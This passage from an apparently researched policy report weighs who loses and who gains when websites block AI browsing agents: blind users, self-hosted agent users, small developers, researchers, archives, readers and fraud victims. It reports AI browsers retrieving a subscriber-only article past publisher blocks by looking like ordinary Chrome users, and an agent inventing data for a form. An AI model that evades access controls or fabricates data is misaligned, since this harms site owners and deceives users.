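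Organisations of blind people have so far complained more about puzzles and prices than about blocked agents. The National Federation of the Blind (NFB), a large American membership organisation, passed 16 resolutions in July 2026, none about blocked agents. In one, the NFB (2026) condemned hCaptcha's "accessibility cookie", which is supposed to let blind visitors skip its puzzles. Users have to register by email and phone, browsers' privacy settings often block the cookie, and users have to start again when it expires. The NFB suggested that websites consider proof of work that runs in the background, though this can be slow on old phones.

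In *Native Speakers*, Lamb (2026) reports on discussions with members of the American Council of the Blind. He considers AI an assistive technology for blind people and calls cost the most immediate barrier to using it. Amazon refused Muse and the banks made their announcements after both organisations had held their summer conventions, so the organisations may give blocked agents more attention in future.

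Lamb also describes an indirect benefit of admitting agents. Agents and screen readers both need text labels on a page's buttons and fields, so a company that prepares its site for agents also makes many of the changes needed for accessibility. A company that refuses agents has less commercial reason to make those changes.

These studies show that some people have a strong need for agents, but not how many people lose access when sites block those agents. None of the studies counted how often a website's defenses stopped a disabled person's agent.

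### People who run their own agents

The next table compares a customer of Meta's Muse with someone who runs the open-source agent OpenClaw on a home computer.

| | Muse customer | OpenClaw user at home |
|---|---|---|
| Shops that have agreed to admit the agent | Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy | None by contract |
| Paid data licences, such as Yelp's | Meta can negotiate one | Rarely practical |
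| Signed requests | Many users share Meta's signature | A personal signature identifies one user |
| Shops that refuse agents | Can easily recognise signed requests | May mistake the agent for its user |
| Mistaken blocks | Meta can contact the site | The user has to find someone to ask |

OpenClaw users aren't always worse off, because a local agent in an ordinary browser may get into a shop that refuses Muse. That access lasts only as long as detectors keep missing the agent. If detectors improve, Muse's customers will still have Meta's agreements, while OpenClaw users will have no equivalent. No study covered here gave the same tasks to both kinds of agent, so the size of the current difference is unknown.

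*AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* (Srinivasan, 2026) describes how an agent could build a reputation without a large operator behind it. Under the CAIP-122 standard, a website sends the agent a random message, and the agent signs it with a key from a digital wallet. Anyone can create such a key. Srinivasan imagines an agent that can point to a record of 10,000 transactions without a violation.

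Building a record under a key could help someone whose agent makes too few requests to get onto a security company's list. But the key would make that person as easy to track as a personal signature does, and a new key would have no record.

### Small developers

A new agent company faces similar obstacles, but it also has to persuade customers that its product will work on the sites they use. Suppose each agreement with a website costs $5,000 in staff and legal time, and customers expect an agent to work on 200 sites. The agreements would cost $1 million in total, which is two cents per user for a company with 50 million users but $200 per user for one with 5,000. These figures are invented, but any fixed cost per website will favour large companies in the same way.

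Srinivasan fears that a few identity providers could become a cartel. She wants "protected pathways" for small developers, with simpler registration and exemptions for the smallest. Those exemptions would need limits. If operators making fewer than 1,000 requests a day didn't have to register, a scraper could pose as 500 small operators and make almost 500,000 requests a day.

Legal threats also discourage small companies. In its brief in Amazon's case against Perplexity, EFF argued that broad liability would leave web tools to companies that were rich, reckless or unaware of the risk. It cited an estimate that suppressing airfare comparison services had cost travellers $7.3 billion a year, with some fares rising by more than 20%. The estimate comes from an advocate's brief and concerns one industry, so it can't be applied to AI agents in general. But it illustrates how the loss of a comparison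 tool can hurt even people who never used it, because they also pay the higher prices.

Amazon's assistant, Rufus, gives information only about products sold on Amazon, according to EFF. A new company's agent could help shoppers more by comparing prices elsewhere, but it would be much less useful if it had to leave out Amazon, the largest shop.

### Researchers and archives

Researchers and archives mostly use crawlers, not agents, but defenses aimed at AI companies stop their programs too. *Detecting Bot Detection* gives a partial measure of this loss: 7% to 15% of sites refused its crawler, which was typical of those used in research.

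The Bamberg researchers also examined 81 studies from 2020 to 2025 that had used automated browsers. Only 5% gave a figure for blocking, and 83% didn't discuss it at all. There may have been little blocking in some of the studies that gave no figure, but readers can't tell which ones.

Missing sites can distort a result as well as shrink the sample, because some security companies block far more than others. Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of websites use a certain tracker and crawls 1,000 sites on Cloudflare's network and 1,000 on Google's. The tracker is on 50% of the first group and 20% of the second, so the true share is 35%. If the crawler is blocked from 37% of the Cloudflare sites and 5% of the Google ones, 505 of the remaining 1,580 sites have the tracker, and the researcher would report 32%.

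Real distortions can be larger. The Bamberg researchers cite a study in which automated crawls meant to measure fingerprinting missed up to 45% of the sites that fingerprinted real visitors, largely because of bot detection and cookie-consent banners.

Researchers and journalists also lose, though their losses are harder to count because nobody can list the investigations that never happened. ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) argues that automation is often the only way to study a large platform at the scale on which it operates. EFF gives two examples of such work. ProPublica's journalists used software that simulated an ordinary customer and found that Amazon's ranking hid the best deals from many shoppers. In another study, researchers sent booking requests to Airbnb hosts and found that guests with distinctively African American names were 16% less likely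 to be accepted than otherwise identical guests with distinctively white names.

Both examples show the value of automated access, but not how much research current defenses prevent. EFF also quotes a 2013 letter in which computer security experts told Congress that some of them had abandoned projects because of legal threats.

Archives such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine need crawlers to save pages before they change or disappear. Unblocking a crawler later can't recover pages that were lost while it was blocked. rud.is, whose writer has run into anti-bot defenses while measuring the internet, calls for any future token system to make an exception for archives, research and accessibility tools. But a scraper could claim the same exception, so someone would have to check who qualified.

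### People who use no agent

The harder an agent is to distinguish from a person, the more a defense against it will affect people too. Columbia Journalism Review's *How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls* reports that the Atlas and Comet browsers both retrieved a 9,000-word subscriber-only article from *MIT Technology Review* when journalists asked for it. The same companies' ordinary chatbots could not, because the magazine had blocked their crawlers. To a website, the Atlas agent looked the same as a person using Chrome. A publisher that wants to stop it may therefore have to add a test or a login that people using Chrome will also face.

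The technology news site 404 Media began requiring readers to register to open articles. *Fighting bots is fighting humans* accepts that publishers may try to keep out programs that collect training data, but argues that registration walls and CAPTCHAs "make the web worse for everybody". It quotes the writer Molly White, who fears that sites trying to stop AI scrapers "will go too far in the anti-human direction".

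Registration takes readers' time and reduces their privacy. Someone who signed up to 30 sites at two minutes each would spend an hour doing so, and 30 companies could then connect an email address with what that person reads. Cloudflare expects more sites to require accounts if their current defenses stop working, which would end free samples such as three articles a month. It also expects more sites to demand that visitors change browsers or turn off a VPN.

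These arguments are mostly about where the web is heading. The 26 people Sakib and colleagues recorded were very rarely refused, but about a tenth of the pages they visited contained hidden challenges, so a site can check many visitors for each one it stops. A group this small can't represent people who use Tor, share an IP address with many others or have an unusual device.

Security measures can also remove a version of a site that some people depend on. According to the NFB, Meta closed Facebook's simple mobile website in November 2024 for security reasons that it declined to explain. Many blind people found that version easier to use than the main site. Users can't tell whether bots were the reason or whether a narrower measure would have worked.

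### People whom blocking protects

Blocking bots can keep a website usable for everyone else. Cloudflare gives the example of a server that can handle 100 requests a second but receives 200. Suppose 60 come from readers and 140 from crawlers. If the server drops requests at random, half of the readers' requests fail, and a page that needs ten successful requests would load completely only about once in 1,000 attempts. If the server blocks the crawlers, it can serve every reader.

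Blocking also protects people who compete with programs for scarce goods. Suppose 5,000 fans each want one of 500 concert tickets, so each has a 10% chance. If 500 fans have agents that buy the moment sales open, those fans get all the tickets and the other 4,500 get none. This can happen without any resellers, and a limit of one ticket each wouldn't prevent it. Refusing agents would restore the 10% chance, but so would drawing names at random from everyone who signed up in the first hour. A draw would also be fairer to people with slow connections and to those who can't use the site without an agent. The seller would still need to stop resellers from entering under many names.

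Account holders need protection from fraud. The CAPTCHA company hCaptcha gave five browser agents tasks involving abuse, and they completed 81 of 89. The company sells protection against such agents and chose the tasks itself. Its test shows that criminals could use ordinary agents, but not how often they do or how much their victims lose. Blocking agents also protects customers from mistakes such as Comet's when it invented data for a form.

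Readers have a stake in whether the sites they read earn money. Srinivasan cites a Pew Research Center finding that people clicked on a search result 8% of the time when Google showed an AI summary, compared with 15% without one. She also describes Tailwind, a free web-design framework. Its founder reported that traffic to its documentation had fallen 40% since early 2023 because AI assistants could write Tailwind code. Users learned about the company's paid products from the documentation, and its revenue fell 80%. The company laid off 75% of its engineers.

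These losses are serious, but blocking agents wouldn't necessarily reverse them. A programmer whose assistant can already write Tailwind code has no reason to visit Tailwind's documentation, even if the site blocks agents. Blocking would help more when the agent needs a live page that the user would otherwise have opened.

The figures on the two sides can't be compared directly. The Bamberg crawl counted refused programs, the Pew research counted clicks, and the fraud test counted completed tasks. None of them measures how much harm a particular block prevents for each legitimate user it turns away, which is what a website's owner would need to know.

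### Three tests of fairness

Even without such a figure, three questions help separate an unfair refusal from a reasonable one. Does the user have another way to get the service? Does the refusal depend on what the client did, or only on what kind of client it is? Can the user appeal?

JPMorgan's refusal of agents that log in with a customer's password is fairly easy to justify. Most customers can log in themselves or share their data through an authorised provider. The bank objects to agents using customers' passwords, not to all outside software. An appeal also matters less when customers keep their accounts and can still use them. The rule would be harder to justify for someone who can't use the bank's website without an agent, because a connection that only shares data won't let them make a payment.

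A blind person whose agent stops at an hCaptcha puzzle is much worse off than a sighted user. The puzzle may have appeared only because the site flagged the visitor's software as suspicious. hCaptcha's accessibility cookie is supposed to let blind users skip the puzzle, but the National Federation of the Blind reports that it often fails. The federation also complains that hCaptcha gives so little information about the cookie that these users are then left "without recourse." The site's owner shares responsibility with the agent's operator, who could make the agent's remote browser work with a screen reader.

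Amazon's refusal of shopping agents is harder to judge because it affects customers so differently. A sighted customer can still open the shop and buy the same product. The refusal covers all shopping agents, including any that behave well. According to FindLaw, Perplexity argued that Amazon was mainly worried about shoppers seeing fewer ads, while Amazon said that Comet's assistant would give them a "degraded shopping experience". Meta can ask Amazon to reconsider, but a Muse user has little influence over the outcome.

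Blind customers can phone Amazon's Disability Access Line for help with orders, but the American Council of the Blind reported in its *2026 Resolutions* (2026) that staff often described products inaccurately. Amazon also sometimes makes callers verify their account by opening a link in a text message and finding a button on a web page, which is difficult or impossible for many blind customers, especially on the phone they are calling from. The council asked Amazon to offer other methods, such as one-time codes or approval in its app. Amazon could use similar checks to let a blind customer authorise a particular agent for one account, with a spending limit, while still refusing other agents.
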